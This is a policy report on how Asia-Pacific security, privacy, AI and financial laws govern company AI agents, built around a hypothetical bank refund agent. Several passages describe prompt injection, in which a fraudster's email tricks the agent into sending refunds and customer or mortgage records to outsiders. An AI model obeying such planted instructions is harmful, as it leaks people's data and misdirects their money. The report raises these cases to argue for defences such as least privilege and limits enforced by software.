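# How Asia-Pacific security, privacy and AI rules shape company controls on AI agents

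## What company AI agents do and which laws reach them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools, such as databases, email or payment systems. Companies in Asia and the Pacific use agents to search and change company records, write to customers and, in some cases, move money. Cybersecurity, privacy, AI and financial rules each cover part of this work, and they differ between Australia, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

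### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A customer of a hypothetical bank with branches in Sydney, Singapore, Mumbai and Shanghai complains that the bank charged a card fee twice. A chatbot produces only text, so it could explain the refund policy but not issue a refund. A fixed program could reverse duplicate charges by itself, but only in cases a programmer foresaw, such as two charges for the same fee and amount within a day. The bank's AI agent starts from the complaint, opens the customer's record, finds the two charges, compares them with the policy, uses the payment system to refund one and drafts a reply. If the second charge turns out to be a late fee, the agent can change its plan, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case.

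Experts have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions within them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how much a human takes part. The bank could let its agent open every customer record but require it to follow a script, or limit it to small refunds but let the model decide how to handle them. These choices create different risks, and a rule that addresses one may do little to reduce the other.

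Most company systems combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA, so a single product often contains both an agent and ordinary automation. In the bank's case, the model might choose who gets a refund while plain code enforces the maximum amount.

For legal purposes, an agent differs from a chatbot because its mistakes are actions. An agent that misreads an account sends money to the wrong person or overwrites a correct record, whereas a chatbot gives a wrong answer that the customer may not believe. Errors can also carry forward, as in IMDA's example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much stock. Agents can also work against each other. One that handles complaints may offer refunds to close cases quickly while another, set up to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold.

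Most uses that companies report are more modest than this. CNA's *Asia is racing to adopt AI agents* (2026) lists drafting emails, writing code and updating documents. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) describes agents that review documents, produce structured assessments and tailor insights for customers. The agents in IMDA's case studies do somewhat more. Dayos, an automation firm headquartered in Singapore, has an agent that reads every internal IT request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Engineers at the Chinese company Tencent use one that can write, test and deploy code.

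It is harder to say how common these agents are in the region. In a survey that the research firm Ponemon published in March 2026, 38 percent of respondents said their organisations had adopted agents, 15 percent fully and 23 percent in part, according to the security association ASIS International. The survey is not specific to Asia-Pacific, "in part" could cover very different levels of use, and adoption has probably risen since. A refund agent is among the more demanding current uses, because the money may leave before anyone has checked. It is still a realistic example, since IMDA's standard examples of what agents do include payments and database changes.

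### The parties around the agent

Several organisations are involved in one refund. The developer builds the AI model or the agent product, and there may be two developers, one that trained the model and another that turned it into software for banks. A cloud host runs the computers and may store the customer records. The bank is the deployer, meaning the company that uses an agent in its own business, whoever built it. A bank employee is assigned to supervise the agent. The customer probably had no say in whether an agent would handle the complaint.

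IMDA notes that a company that builds and uses its own agent is both developer and deployer. If the bank runs a separate subsidiary in each city, a single developer's product legally has four deployers. The distinction matters because a regulator may hold the deployer accountable for software that someone else wrote, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports from Singapore.

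### Four kinds of rule

Different rules apply to the refund agent for different reasons. Cybersecurity law applies because the agent logs in to the bank's systems, and anyone who takes over that login can damage them. The stricter duties usually fall on critical infrastructure operators, which are companies the law designates as running an essential service. Large banks are likely to be among them. Data protection law applies as soon as the agent opens a named customer's record. AI-specific rules apply because the agent contains an AI model, or because of what the model does. Financial rules apply because the bank is licensed, and would apply in some form even if a person handled the refunds. A furniture shop running the same software would not be subject to the financial rules, and probably not to the stricter cybersecurity duties, but it would still have to comply with data protection law.

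One mistake can trigger several of these laws. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in an email, and the bank's agent reads it while handling a complaint and sends out a refund along with another customer's address. The bank then has to deal with a security incident, a leak of personal data and a faulty payment, possibly with a different authority for each. It also has an "AI incident" if the local AI rules recognise that category.

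The categories are untidy in practice. Hong Kong's main guide to AI for companies, for instance, comes from its privacy commissioner.

### Binding rules and guidance

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or enforceable standard whose breach carries a legal penalty. Guidance is official advice without a penalty of its own, although a regulator may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* against treating the two as interchangeable when comparing countries. A statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works. Companies can ignore a voluntary guide without being fined, even if it explains a practice in more detail than any statute.

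A law called an "act" can still work more like guidance for the bank's purposes. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but according to Prabhakar and colleagues, it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies.

Companies cannot always safely ignore voluntary guidance. Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. A bank that ignored the framework and whose agent then lost customers' money would presumably find it harder to show that it had been careful.

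Advice from a financial supervisor carries even more weight. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the supervisor already has the firm on its register and talks to it routinely, so a firm that disregards a guidance note can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next meeting. An expert on Japan whom they interviewed said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

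The newest example in the region is the set of guidelines on AI risk that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they set supervisory expectations for every financial institution but let each firm tailor its approach to its risks. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a regulation tracker, confirms that the guidelines cover AI agents. It says the provisions on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028. MAS seems to consider the question of agents still open, since it plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS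 rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

### The main instruments in seven jurisdictions

Every jurisdiction has more than one instrument of each kind. For a bank with an agent, these are the natural places to start:

| Jurisdiction | Cybersecurity | Data protection | AI-specific | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act: binding, July 2018 | Privacy Act: binding, January 1989 | Guidance for AI Adoption: guidance, October 2025 | Prudential Standard CPS 234 on information security: binding, July 2019 |
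| China | Cybersecurity Law: binding, June 2017 | Personal Information Protection Law: binding, November 2021 | Interim Measures for generative AI services: binding, August 2023 | Data security measures for banks and insurers: binding, December 2024 |
| Hong Kong | Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance: binding, January 2026 | Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance: binding, December 1996 | Privacy commissioner's model framework for AI: guidance, June 2024 | Monetary Authority circular on generative AI and consumers: guidance, August 2024 |
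| India | CERT-In cybersecurity directions: binding, June 2022 | Digital Personal Data Protection Act: binding, in stages from November 2025 | AI Governance Guidelines: guidance, November 2025 | Reserve Bank direction on IT governance: binding, April 2024 |
| Japan | Cyber Response Capability Enhancement Act: binding, in stages from 2025 | Act on the Protection of Personal Information: binding, April 2005 | AI Promotion Act: statute without penalties for companies, September 2025 | Financial Services Agency cybersecurity guidelines: guidance, October 2024 |
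| Singapore | Cybersecurity Act: binding, August 2018 | Personal Data Protection Act: binding, July 2014 | IMDA's framework for agents: guidance, January 2026 | MAS guidelines on AI risk: guidance, October 2027 and October 2028 |
| South Korea | Information and Communications Network Act: binding, July 2001 | Personal Information Protection Act: binding, September 2011 | AI Basic Act: binding, January 2026 | Electronic Financial Transactions Act: binding, January 2007 |

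Cybersecurity and data protection law is binding in all seven jurisdictions, but only China and South Korea have binding AI-specific rules backed by penalties. Among the bank's four cities, Shanghai has a binding entry of every kind, Sydney and Mumbai have three each, and Singapore has two. Singapore's count understates how strict it is, because MAS also has older binding notices on banks' technology.

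Much of this law is older than the AI agents it now governs. The drafters of Australia's Privacy Act 1988 did not have in mind software that would read a customer's file and decide what to do about it, so a regulator has to apply the 1988 wording to what agents do now.

### What the mapping of twenty jurisdictions found

Schwab and colleagues published the widest recent comparison of AI rules in August 2026. It covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, all of which it classes as "AI middle powers", meaning jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer but whose markets or rules are still influential. In June and July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded each provision on assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also noted where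 a full search found nothing.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Japan, Singapore and India rely mainly on voluntary tools and on testing that the government carries out or publishes methods for. Japan had 25 provisions, none in binding law. India had 20 provisions from nine instruments, one of them binding. Singapore had thirteen instruments, three of them binding. Australia had 45 provisions, more than any jurisdiction outside the European Union, but its binding provisions all came from rules for particular sectors. South Korea is the exception, with a general AI statute that binds companies across the economy. Schwab and colleagues judge that South Korea differs from its neighbours that favour voluntary tools as much as either differs from the European Union.

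These findings concern general-purpose AI, the broad models that developers train and others build on. The study did not look at company agents, and its sample does not include China or Hong Kong. Its scope rules also excluded most laws that do not mention AI, which make up most of the binding laws in the table above. Japan, the clearest example, has no binding law in the mapping, but a bank there whose agent mishandled customer records would have to answer under a privacy act in force since 2005. "Mostly voluntary" therefore fairly describes Japan's rules for developers of AI models, but not its rules for a bank that uses them.

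One of the study's findings does apply to the refund agent. The sector-specific provisions aimed at a developer's own model were all unenforceable, and the enforceable ones covered systems already running inside a supervised organisation, such as the bank's agent.

### Whether the differences matter

Legal texts can differ greatly without changing what companies do, so this report asks whether these differences lead companies to give agents different permissions, keep different records, require different approvals and respond differently to failures. For the bank, this means asking whether its agent has a lower refund limit in Mumbai than in Sydney, whether it keeps a fuller log in Shanghai, who must approve a large payment in Singapore, and how soon staff in each city call the regulator after a failure.

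Schwab and colleagues relay an argument for each answer. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can divide up AI compliance cheaply by keeping the same model everywhere and changing only the paperwork for each market. On that view, the bank would run one agent and keep four sets of documents. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs so much that the strictest rules become the baseline everywhere. An agent falls somewhere between the two. Changing a refund limit for one city takes a line of configuration, but rebuilding the log so that the bank can reconstruct every step is a larger job that it would rather do once.

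The legal texts may determine few of the bank's controls. Prabhakar and colleagues note that existing policy instruments often fail to address directly who has authority over an agent's actions, who monitors them and who can intervene. Where the rules don't cover these questions, the bank has to choose for itself, and it may choose the same controls in all four cities. Any difference between cities would still need explaining, since a lower refund ceiling in one could reflect a stricter regulator or just more fraud.

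## Who is legally responsible for an agent's actions

An AI agent cannot be legally responsible for anything. It has no money to pay a fine, so when the bank's refund agent pays the wrong customer, the regulator and the customer who was owed the refund have to identify a company that is responsible. The seven jurisdictions choose that company in four ways, and most use more than one.

### Four ways to choose the responsible company

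China's Cybersecurity Law places its duties on network operators, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. The bank's Shanghai branch is a network operator, whoever wrote its software. China's Interim Measures for generative AI use a narrower category, the service provider, meaning an organisation that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. The measures make providers responsible for the content their services produce, and exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The Shanghai branch would be a provider if customers chatted with the agent, but probably not if the agent only worked on complaints in the back office.

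South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates AI business operators, roughly the companies that provide an AI product or service to someone else. Whether the Act covers a company therefore depends largely on what counts as "providing".

Data protection law in all seven jurisdictions places responsibility first on the organisation that controls the personal data. India calls it a data fiduciary and Hong Kong a data user, but the test is similar in both and looks at who decides why and how to use the data. For customer records, that is the bank. Australia's test is wider, because its Privacy Act applies to any organisation within its scope that holds the data, which can include a software supplier.

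In Singapore, Japan, Australia and India, general law determines much of the remaining responsibility for an agent's actions. Contract, negligence and consumer law apply to what a company does, whether or not it uses software. India's government has adopted this approach as policy, concluding in its AI guidelines that existing laws can govern AI applications and that India does not need a separate law at this stage (quoted in Park, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, 2026).

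General law can still be hard to apply to software that acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a program that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. To decide what the seller knew, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. It held that the exchange had broken its contract. That reasoning relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. An AI agent does not work like that, so a court might instead have to ask what the employee who instructed it knew. The company would be a party to the contract either way.

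### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT's non-binding guide to operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, sets out the Act's two classes of operator. A development business operator develops AI and provides it to others. A use business operator uses AI provided by a developer to offer AI products or services. One company can be both. The Act also defines a user, who receives an AI product or service, and an affected person, whose life, physical safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects.

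Under the ministry's reading of South Korea's AI Act, operators are developers and resellers, while a company that uses AI in its own business is a user. This is narrower than the term "use business operator" suggests, since it sounds like another name for a deployer, and the European Union's AI Act, the model for South Korea's, places duties on deployers. According to Park, a law professor who sat on the presidential council that later criticised the Korean Act, the ministry worried about burdening every industry and gave more weight to "provides" than to "use".

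Park illustrates the result with hiring software that one company develops, another resells, and a third uses to choose staff, rejecting a job applicant. European law requires the hiring company to protect the applicant. In South Korea, as the ministry interprets the law, the developer and the reseller must protect the hiring company. The applicant benefits directly only from the provision on impact assessments, which operators need only try to carry out.

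#### Does the Act cover internal use?

Practitioners disagree about how far South Korea's AI Basic Act covers companies that use their own AI. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes a fairly narrow exclusion for internal experiments, testing and reference. The law firm Shin & Kim treats a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening as both classes of operator, and as a provider of high-impact AI. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at another Korean firm, pointed out at a seminar in November 2026 that a lender with its own screening model could argue that it provides no AI to anyone, because its customers receive a loan rather than an AI service. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang asked the legislature to rule out this argument, since applicants who don't know that AI assessed them can hardly challenge the result.

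For now, the Act's operator duties don't apply to a company that only uses an agent internally, because the ministry that enforces the Act interprets it that way. Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation* reports that ministry official Siseop Shim said at a January 2026 briefing that only those who provide AI services or products are operators. The ministry's guidelines also exclude companies that sell only the results of AI. These interpretations don't bind a court, though, and Park argues that the statutory words "by use of" fit a deployer better than a reseller. A lender that built its own model to judge applicants seems to have the weakest claim to being only a user.

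Suppose the bank opens a branch in Seoul. If its refund agent works in the back office and customers see only the refund, the branch is a user. If customers talk to the agent in the bank's app, the branch is providing an AI service and becomes an operator, even if another company built the model. Bizhankook explains that the duty to disclose AI falls on the business that delivers the service to customers, not on the company that supplies the model. A customer-facing chatbot can therefore bring the bank under the Act even if it has no access to accounts, while a back-office agent that moves money may not.

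#### The test for high-impact AI

The Act's heavier duties apply only to high-impact AI, meaning systems that operate in a listed area and can significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, transport, decisions by public bodies and the assessment of school pupils. It also lists judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments, and the government can add areas by decree.

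Returning a duplicate card fee would probably not count as high-impact AI. Approving loans might, but the ministry has limited when it does. In Shim's example, the system falls outside the category because a bank employee reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. According to Park, the ministry has said that few uses besides highly automated cars currently qualify.

A bank can therefore avoid the duty to arrange human oversight by already having a human make the decision. That is sensible if the employee examines each loan, but much less so if the employee approves whatever the software recommends. Kang objected that a human signature does not settle the question, because someone still has to find out how far the AI's score determined the result. Park notes that the ministry's guideline covers certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects. A bank would therefore be unwise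 to rely on the signature alone. Kang also found it unclear whether insurance pricing and automated investment are high-impact.

An operator has to check in advance whether its system is high-impact. It can ask the ministry to confirm the answer, but need not.

#### Duties, penalties and the grace period

Article 34 of the Act requires operators of high-impact AI to run plans for managing risk and protecting users. As far as technically feasible, they must also be able to explain the AI's final results and the main criteria behind them, and to outline its training data. A person must manage and oversee the system. The Act's enforcement decree also requires operators to publish that person's name and contact details and the main points of their plans, and to keep evidence of their measures for five years.

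The ministry says an operator can decide, according to the risk, whether a person intervenes constantly or only in exceptional cases, and can assign this oversight to existing staff. That person must, in the ministry's view, have clear authority and clear criteria for stepping in at once when something goes wrong.

Under the decree, a use business operator can rely on the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, as long as it has not significantly changed what the system does. This provision does not extend to human oversight or records. It also does not cover a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system and provides that system to others, because the ministry treats such a company as a developer.

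Two other duties fall mainly on large developers. Operators must manage safety risks throughout a system's life if it was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and also meets tests of technical novelty and risk. Foreign operators above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of 1 trillion won, must appoint a local representative. In January 2026 only Google and OpenAI met those thresholds, according to Asia Business Daily.

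Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) for three failures: not telling users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, not appointing a required representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a breach. Poor oversight alone would first lead to an order. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year on investigations and fines, ending no earlier than January 2027. During that period, it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

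The fine is trivial for a bank, but an order to suspend a system could be expensive. The Act seems more likely to affect the bank through its supplier, which may redesign its product or change its terms to comply.

#### Changes under discussion

Amendments to South Korea's AI Basic Act that took effect on 21 July 2026 covered public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups, while companies continued to complain about the criteria for high-impact AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Members of the National Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 2026). One bill, from lawmaker Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues, would require operators to set the scope of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

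The bill fits agents better than anything now in the Act. But unless the Assembly also changes who counts as an operator, the duty would fall on the company that supplies the agent and not on a bank that uses it internally, even though the bank decides which systems the agent can open.

Park reports that the presidential council has asked the ministry to amend the Act so that it protects affected persons instead of users and divides duties more clearly between developers, distributors and deployers. In November 2026 the council also decided that the government should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Bringing deployers into the Act could count as either a clarification or a new duty, so it is unclear whether the council's decision favors it.

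### Japan and Singapore: responsibility without AI penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act applies to more companies than South Korea's AI law and requires much less of them. It covers businesses that use AI in their work as well as those that develop or provide AI products, so it applies to a Tokyo branch with a back-office agent. The branch's main obligations are to try to use AI actively to improve its business and to cooperate with government policy.

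The Act mostly gives tasks to the government. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan and guidelines in line with international norms. The government also has to study cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and can advise the companies involved. Companies are not fined for ignoring the advice. Customers who lose money must instead rely mainly on their contract with the bank and on the Civil Code, which makes employers liable for wrongs their staff commit at work.

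Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents neither creates nor removes legal liability. A bank that uses an agent still owes customers the money in their accounts and must still protect their data under the Personal Data Protection Act. The Act makes an organisation as responsible for data that a supplier processes on its behalf as for data it processes itself.

The regulator enforces these duties. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore PDPC fines travel agency for data breach* (2026) describes an October 2025 case in which the Personal Data Protection Commission ordered the travel agency Air Sino-Euro to pay S$47,000 after an attacker took the data of 336,759 people from its booking system. No AI was involved, but a bank whose agent exposed its records would face the same duty. The fine was about 14 Singapore cents per person, but the total is still more than the highest fine in South Korea's AI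 Basic Act.

### Three failures of the refund agent

#### A defect in the vendor's model

Suppose the vendor that developed the bank's agent updates the underlying model, and the new version sometimes confuses customers with similar names. When it does, it refunds the wrong person and sends them another customer's details.

The bank answers to its customers in all seven jurisdictions. It holds their accounts, while the vendor usually has no contract with them. For the leaked data, the regulator will also normally start with the bank, but the vendor's position differs:

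| Jurisdiction | Who answers for customers' data | Position of a vendor that processes the data for the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Any organisation within the Privacy Act that holds the data | Answers directly too, if it holds the data |
| China | The company that decides how and why to use the data | Must protect the data and help that company comply |
| Hong Kong | The data user | No direct duty; the data user must control it by contract or other means |
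| India | The data fiduciary | No direct duty; the fiduciary answers for it |
| Japan | The business that handles the data | Usually has duties of its own; the bank must supervise it |
| Singapore | The organisation that the vendor works for | Must protect the data, delete it when no longer needed and tell the organisation about breaches |
| South Korea | The personal information controller | Has duties of its own; counts as the controller's staff in damages claims |

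India's row describes the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, whose main duties start in May 2027 under rules the government issued in November 2025. The table assumes that the vendor handles the bank's data. If the model runs entirely on the bank's own computers, data protection law may not apply to the vendor, even though the vendor caused the defect.

The bank may not have broken the law. In Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia, the security duty requires reasonable or practicable steps, so a bank that tested the update and limited the agent's access might have complied. China and South Korea are stricter in claims for damages. The company that controls the data has to prove that it was not at fault, so a bank there needs evidence about a model it did not build.

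A case in Singapore shows that blame can shift to a supplier. In 2022 an unknown attacker got into a customer database that Ascentis managed for Starbucks, exposing the data of about 332,774 people, according to the regulator, the PDPC. Ascentis had to pay a penalty of S$10,000, Marketing-Interactive reported. Starbucks still had to report the breach and deal with the regulator, and the PDPC lists it among companies that gave undertakings, or formal promises to improve.

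South Korea's AI Basic Act adds little here because a refund agent is probably not high-impact. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, argued at the November seminar that the Act does not adequately divide responsibility between developers and the companies that run agents, or provide for compensation. Jeong singled out models that work properly when supplied but become defective after an update or further training.

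#### A permission that the bank set too wide

Now suppose the model works as the vendor described, but the bank has let the agent open every customer's file when it needs only card accounts. A fraudster's email tricks the agent into sending out mortgage records.

The bank is legally responsible in all seven jurisdictions. It has much less of an excuse because it chose what the agent could open, and that choice is part of protecting the data. In Shanghai, the branch also has a network operator's security duties. In Seoul, it has a controller's duties under privacy law even if it is only a "user" under the AI Basic Act. The vendor might share responsibility if it shipped the agent with broad access on by default or described the settings misleadingly, but the bank would have to prove that.

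#### An employee with an unapproved tool

An employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used AI to generate a script for sending email, and the script exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers.

The AI in that case wrote code that the employee ran, so it was not acting as an agent, but this makes little difference to legal responsibility. Singapore's data protection law treats what employees do in the course of their work as the employer's conduct, whether or not the employer knew or approved. Hong Kong has a similar rule, with a defence for employers that took practicable steps to prevent the act. Australia also treats what staff do in performing their duties as the organisation's conduct. Japan and South Korea require companies to supervise employees who handle personal data. China's Civil Code makes employers liable for harm that staff cause in their work, and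 Indian courts reach much the same result through case law.

If a bank employee connected an unapproved agent to the complaints inbox, the bank would therefore be legally responsible almost everywhere. A written ban would help the bank only if it had also trained its staff and tried to block such tools. The employee might lose their job, and a bank executive might have to explain the failure under separate financial rules. The agent's developer is the least likely to pay, because its only agreement with the bank is probably the standard terms that the employee clicked through.

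### What contracts can and cannot shift

A contract can require the vendor to repay the bank for losses from a defective update. It can also require the vendor to give notice of updates, provide access to logs and help with investigations. A large bank has the bargaining power to negotiate these terms, but a furniture shop will probably have to accept the vendor's standard cap on liability.

A bank's contract with a vendor cannot transfer the duties the bank owes to its customers and regulators. India's data protection act explicitly keeps the fiduciary responsible whatever it has agreed with others, and Singapore's rule on suppliers has the same effect. Customers are not party to the contract and do not have to wait for the two companies to settle who was at fault. The bank also bears the risk that its vendor cannot pay. The law may also bar a vendor from reimbursing a regulatory fine, depending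 on the country and the offence.

South Korea's enforcement decree lets a use business operator ask the developer for the materials it needs to comply, and the developer must try to cooperate. Because the definition of an operator is narrow, a bank may count only as a user, in which case it has no such right and must negotiate for the information.

### Should developers or deployers carry more of the responsibility?

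The argument for putting more responsibility on developers is that deployers cannot control a model's behaviour if they cannot inspect the model. The bank did not train the model, cannot see most of how it works and may not know when an update has changed its behaviour. The developer can find a defect once and fix it for every customer, whereas each deployer would have to discover it separately. If only deployers are liable, developers have less reason to look for defects.

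Developers reply that only the deployer decides what the agent can access. Park makes a similar argument against the ministry's guidelines, which ask developers to monitor systems in use and collect feedback. A developer usually has no contact with the people affected and no practical way to step in, while the deployer often has considerable control. The software industry group BSA asked the South Korean government to divide duties by each company's role and to delete a draft provision that it thought would confuse that division. Its members sell software, so they have an interest in the answer, but the point about access is still right.

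Being unable to inspect a model is also a weaker excuse than it may seem, because an operator can still test it. In its advice on open-source models, the Ministry of Science and ICT accepts that an operator may not fully understand a model's internal logic, and recommends focusing on inputs and outputs, including by deliberately trying to make the model fail. A bank could test a closed model the same way, for example by running old complaints through each updated version before letting the agent handle real money.

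Access limits matter most for the defects that testing will inevitably miss. If an agent can refund at most $50 without approval, a defective model can still make many small mistakes, but it cannot empty an account in one payment. The deployer is therefore usually better placed to limit the damage, while the developer is better placed to prevent the defect. It would make sense for the bank to compensate the customer first, then recover the money from the vendor if a defect in the model caused the loss.

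The law in all seven jurisdictions already does the first part of this fairly well. The second part depends mostly on contracts, and therefore on which party had more bargaining power when they signed. Australia's proposed offences for AI developers would shift some of the burden by statute.

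## Limits on what agents may do and when people must approve

To refund a card fee, the bank's agent has to log in, open the customer's record and use the payment system. The bank can restrict the agent at each step, require an employee to approve the payment, and keep a way to stop the agent and undo its work. Binding law in the seven jurisdictions mostly concerns access to the records. Guidance on the other controls is largely voluntary, and some of the most detailed comes from Singapore.

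### Singapore's framework for agents

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it is meant both for companies that build their own agents and for those that buy them. The advice has four parts, which the framework calls dimensions:

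1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The bank decides whether refunds are a suitable job for an agent, then limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. Managers, product teams, security staff and users each have defined responsibilities, and people approve the most important actions.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. The bank tests the agent, releases it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
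4. Enable end-user responsibility. Customers learn what the agent can do, and employees who work with it get training.

IMDA's risk assessment considers separately how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. A refund agent's failures could be serious because it handles money and personal data, and some of its actions are hard to reverse. The likelihood of failure depends on how complex the task is, how much the agent decides for itself and whether it reads material from outsiders, such as customers' emails. The bank might therefore use ordinary code for identical duplicate charges and give the agent only the complaints that need interpretation.

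IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented, and revised it again on 5 June. The new version keeps the same four dimensions but treats access controls and logging as core parts of an agent. It adds the risks that arise when agents interact with each other, and two more risk factors, system complexity and the use of other companies' agents. It also distinguishes firms that supply agent platforms from those that build applications on them, and recommends reviewing changes to an agent because even a small change can affect every connected system. Much of the added length is company case studies.

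The most practical addition for the bank is IMDA's advice to prefer limits enforced by software over instructions in the agent's prompt, especially for risky actions. An instruction never to refund more than $50 usually works, but the agent may misunderstand it, or a fraudster may persuade the agent to ignore it. A payment system that rejects larger refunds still enforces the limit in those cases.

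### A refund request, step by step

#### Agent identity

If the agent logs in with an employee's password, the bank's records show that the employee made the refund. IMDA therefore recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The bank should link that identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

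Many companies don't treat AI agents as having their own identities. In a survey cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9 percent of organisations did, while 45.6 percent ran agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software.

In October 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) issued a consultation draft of an addendum on securing agentic AI. The addendum recommends a registry of trusted agents. The bank would list each agent it has approved, so that the payment system could reject unlisted agents and impersonators. The addendum also recommends short-lived credentials. The refund agent would prove its identity to a login server and receive a digital token that expired after, say, ten minutes. A thief who copied the token could use it for at most ten minutes, whereas a stolen permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. Under the addendum,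 agents also shouldn't pass privileges to one another without explicit authorisation. The addendum is voluntary, although Otsuka and colleagues describe these measures as requirements.

A valid token shows which agent is calling and what it may access, but not whether the request makes sense. If a fraudster's email has tricked the refund agent, the agent still presents a genuine token, which gives the payment system no reason to refuse the request. Otsuka and colleagues regard this as a gap in every current authentication method, because these methods check the credential but not why the agent is acting.

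Identity also becomes harder to track when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the refund agent asks a payment agent to send the money. One existing method issues a token that shows the payment system both the user and the agent acting for that user. Each further handover should narrow the permissions, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every system in a chain of agents verify this. IMDA acknowledges similar gaps, including for agents that serve several people with different permissions. For now, a bank that wants to know who authorised a refund has good reason to limit the number of handovers.

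The general privacy and cybersecurity laws of the seven jurisdictions don't require an agent to have its own identity. South Korea's rules come close. The security standards under its Personal Information Protection Act require a separate account for each person who handles personal data and generally prohibit sharing accounts. The drafters were thinking of employees, but a bank whose agent used a clerk's account would struggle to justify that under the rule.

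#### Access limited to the task

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent handling a disputed card fee, for example, should have access only to that customer's card account, and only while the complaint is open. IMDA recommends permissions that expire and that the agent can't transfer. An employee also shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the employee has.

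South Korea's security standards explicitly require least privilege, limiting access to personal data to the minimum that a person's work requires. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to set reasonable permissions for handling data. From May 2027, India's data protection rules will require access controls. Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore have broader duties to protect personal data, and a regulator there could easily decide that an agent able to open every customer's file breached those duties.

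The difficulty is mostly technical. Companies usually assign permissions to a job and leave them unchanged for months, but the permissions an agent needs change with every complaint. IMDA notes that current systems handle such changes badly. A bank may have to settle for several agents with narrow, fixed permissions, which are less convenient than one agent with adjustable permissions but easier to check.

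#### Permitted tools

The refund agent needs tools to read charges, look up the refund policy, issue a refund and draft a reply, but not to change a customer's address or browse the web. IMDA recommends removing unnecessary tools and making the rest accept only strict input formats. The refund tool could accept only the reference number of an existing charge and return the money only to the card that paid it. An agent that confused two customers could still refund the wrong charge, but it couldn't send money to a fraudster's account.

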